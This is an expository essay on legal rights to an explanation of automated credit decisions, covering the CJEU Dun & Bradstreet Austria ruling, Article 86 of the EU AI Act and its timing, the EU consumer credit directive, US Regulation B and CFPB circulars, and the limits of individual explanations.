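The main ruling on what Article 15 requires is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told CK only that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. The score it sent her even suggested that her credit was very good.

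An Austrian court found in 2019 that this information was insufficient. The agency added nothing, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, declined to act. CK went to court again. An expert whom the second court appointed concluded that she needed at least:

- the personal data that went into each factor
- the formula
- the value she received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

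To let her check all this, the expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. The agency has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a form that lets CK understand which of her data it used. The Court reasoned that the right is meant to let people contest decisions, which they can't do effectively without knowing the reasons.

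Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of a model doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. The Court suggested that a national court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, the refused borrower could be told, "You would have got the loan without the missed payment."

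The Court's what-if question is a counterfactual. A company that sends its customers a chart of Shapley values instead may not answer it, because the feature with the largest value isn't always the one whose change would help most.

Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. Under the ruling, a company that wants to withhold information on this ground must disclose it to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the applicant can see. The Court also rejected an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

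### Two ways to divide up explanations

Before this ruling, legal scholars disagreed about whether the GDPR gave people any right to the reasons for an individual decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) argued that it did not, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They distinguished a system's functionality, such as its general criteria, from the reasons for a specific decision, such as how it weighted one applicant's data. In their view, the binding articles covered only functionality.

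Their argument relied partly on timing. Articles 13 and 14 use the same phrase as Article 15, "meaningful information about the logic involved", but cover what a company must tell people around the time it obtains their data. Usually it hasn't made a decision by then, so it has no reasons to give. If the phrase means the same thing in all three articles, Article 15 can't require reasons for a specific decision either.

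The Court of Justice agreed that the three articles belong together but gave more weight to the purpose of the right. Because the ruling covers the result as well as the mechanism, the claim that EU law gives people no right to an explanation of a decision is no longer correct. But "procedure and principles" could still mean something fairly general, so companies and applicants will probably keep arguing about how much detail a given case requires.

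In *Slave to the Algorithm?*, Edwards and Veale (2017) divided explanations into model-centric and subject-centric ones. A model-centric explanation covers the model as a whole, including its training data, tested performance and overall logic. A subject-centric explanation starts from one person's data. It might describe which changes would have altered the outcome, which training cases most resemble the person, or how often the model is wrong about similar people.

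The last of these is a fact about a group, but it can matter a great deal to one person. If the model wrongly refused a third of applicants with a single missed payment, the borrower would have a good argument for a human review. That error rate wouldn't be the reason she was refused, so neither an attribution nor a counterfactual would include it. Someone contesting a decision may therefore need more than an instance-specific explanation.

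### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act added a separate right, whose current text appears in the European Commission's *Article 86*. It covers decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then require the organisation that used the system, rather than its developer, to provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

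Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so it can cover a loan officer who reads a model's score and then refuses the loan. An explanation of the model can't show how the score affected the decision, because that depends on the officer. If the officer refuses everyone below 50 points, the score determines the outcome. But if a forged payslip would have led the officer to refuse the borrower anyway, even a perfect explanation of her score would give her the wrong reason for the refusal.

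The Article 86 right also applies "only to the extent that" other EU law doesn't already provide it. An opinion published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that it remains overshadowed by the GDPR right and may have little practical effect.

For consumer loans, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) gives consumers a right to a clear explanation of an automated credit assessment, including its logic, its risks and its effect on the decision. They can also give their point of view and ask the lender to review the decision. Regulation Tomorrow (2023) reported that member states would have to apply the rules from 20 November 2026.

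Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, concludes that Article 86 therefore doesn't apply to credit scoring. This seems slightly too broad. The directive doesn't mention the AI system's role in the lender's procedure, so an applicant could argue that Article 86 still covers that role.

The 2026 amendment to the AI Act makes it harder to determine when the right in Article 86 starts to apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the main duties for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. But Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and has no exception for Article 86, so on its face the right already applies.

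Two other provisions make this much less useful to applicants than it sounds:

- The rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed part of Chapter III. An organisation could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027.
- Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to most high-risk systems already in use before that date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and users have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

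Taken literally, the second provision would let a private lender keep its current model indefinitely without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86. A refused applicant probably can't rely on that right before December 2027, even though the amendment didn't postpone it. For now, the GDPR and the credit directive are safer grounds for requesting an explanation.

### Specific reasons in the United States

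Rights outside the EU vary widely. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), India's data protection act entitles people to a summary of their data and how it is processed, but not to any information about a decision. In the United States, lenders have had to give refused applicants reasons since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, set out the requirements in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender has to tell the applicant specifically what the "principal reason(s)" for an adverse action were. An adverse action can be a refusal of credit, or a lower limit or worse terms on an existing account. A lender can't just cite its internal policies or write that the applicant's score was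 too low. The reasons must be factors the lender actually scored, even if an applicant wouldn't see their relevance, as with the age of a car.

The borrower's letter would therefore have to name the missed payment. But Regulation B doesn't require the lender to describe how or why a factor counted against her, so she could learn that the missed payment mattered but not whether the lender would have approved her without it. The American rule requires something closer to an attribution, while the example from the Court of Justice is a counterfactual.

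Like a Shapley value, a "principal reason" depends on the comparison. The official interpretations of Regulation B let lenders choose among several methods. One compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who scored at or just above the pass mark, and another uses the average among all applicants. Suppose an applicant to another lender has these points:

| | Payment history | Income |
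|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 20 | 30 |
| Average near the pass mark | 35 | 35 |
| Average of all applicants | 30 | 50 |

Compared with people near the pass mark, the applicant is 15 points short on payment history and 5 short on income, so payment history is the principal reason. Compared with all applicants, the gaps are 10 and 20, so the principal reason is income. This lender could give both reasons, but a lender with 50 factors has to choose among them.

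In the 2022 circular, the CFPB concluded that lenders may not use complex algorithms if doing so leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. The CFPB adds in the first endnote that explanation methods applied after training only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation. This condition is demanding because LIME, Shapley values and other methods can explain the same output quite differently.

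In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders can't rely on the checklist of common reasons in its sample forms if those reasons don't specifically and accurately describe the case. A lender would break this rule if it ticked "insufficient income" for the borrower with the missed payment because that reason fits most refusals.

The CFPB withdrew the first circular on 12 May 2025, in a notice that withdrew 67 guidance documents, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) from the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), a nonprofit. Lenders can't be sure that the second is still current guidance. NCLC's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) doesn't begin with the same withdrawal notice, but the page for the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) now contains only the words "Content has been archived".

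Withdrawing a circular does not repeal the act or the regulation it interprets, so the duty to give specific reasons doesn't depend on either circular. According to NCLC's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the notice didn't dispute the content of the documents it withdrew. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) adds that the withdrawal wasn't necessarily final. Lenders have lost only the regulator's statement of how the old rules apply to new models.

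### The burden on the applicant

Edwards and Veale doubt that a right to an explanation protects people well. To benefit from it, an applicant has to know about the right, understand the explanation, notice a mistake and pursue a complaint, often without the time, money or expertise to do so. They call the belief that individual rights will solve the problem a "transparency fallacy" and put more hope in impact assessments and certification, which examine a system before it harms anyone.

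Individual reasons can also hide a fault that affects many people. Suppose 100 of the lender's 1,000 applicants live in buildings where several flats share one street address. Of the 30 applicants refused because of a missed payment, 15 live in these buildings. That is 15% of the applicants from these buildings, compared with 1.7% of other applicants. The credit agency may be mixing up neighbours' records, or applicants from these buildings may really miss more payments.

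Each of the 30 letters correctly names the factor the model used, but none shows the difference between the two rates. If two people complain, the lender may correct their files and leave the matching process unchanged.

One reply is that a duty to give reasons can change how lenders behave even if few applicants act on the reasons. The CFPB's 2022 circular cites court decisions and a Senate report for the view that lenders who know they must explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate. The duty should work best against open discrimination, because a lender whose model penalises a neutral-looking factor that correlates with race can truthfully give that factor as its reason.

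How much applicants have to do also depends on the law. The EU credit directive requires lenders to tell refused applicants about the automated assessment and how to contest it, but applicants have to request the explanation. American lenders have to either send the reasons or tell applicants how to get them. Applicants who are sent the reasons automatically don't have to request them, but they still have to recognise an error.

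Górski makes a different criticism, that a lender can give a technically correct explanation that leaves the applicant with nothing to act on. He calls this a "regulatory fiction" and argues that lenders should also justify their decisions by legal and social standards. For example, "your age contributed 40% to the refusal" explains the decision but doesn't show that the lender was entitled to use age that way.

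A lender can write a respectable justification for a decision that it made on other grounds. Regulation B guards against this by requiring lenders to state the factors they actually used. An applicant who wants to contest a decision would benefit from having both the justification and the actual reasons, since the reasons show what the lender has to justify.

Under the GDPR, supervisory authorities can obtain all the personal data and other information they need for their work, so they don't have to rely on letters to applicants. They could compare refusal rates between types of address, or check whether a lender obeys the credit directive's ban on using social networks as an outside source of data. Such checks are much better suited to finding the shared-address fault than 30 separate complaints.

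But an audit can't replace an explanation of the borrower's own case. If the audit found that the agency matched 99% of records correctly, a regulator might reasonably approve the system. A borrower whose record was in the other 1% would still be without a loan, and would need to know about the missed payment to get it corrected.
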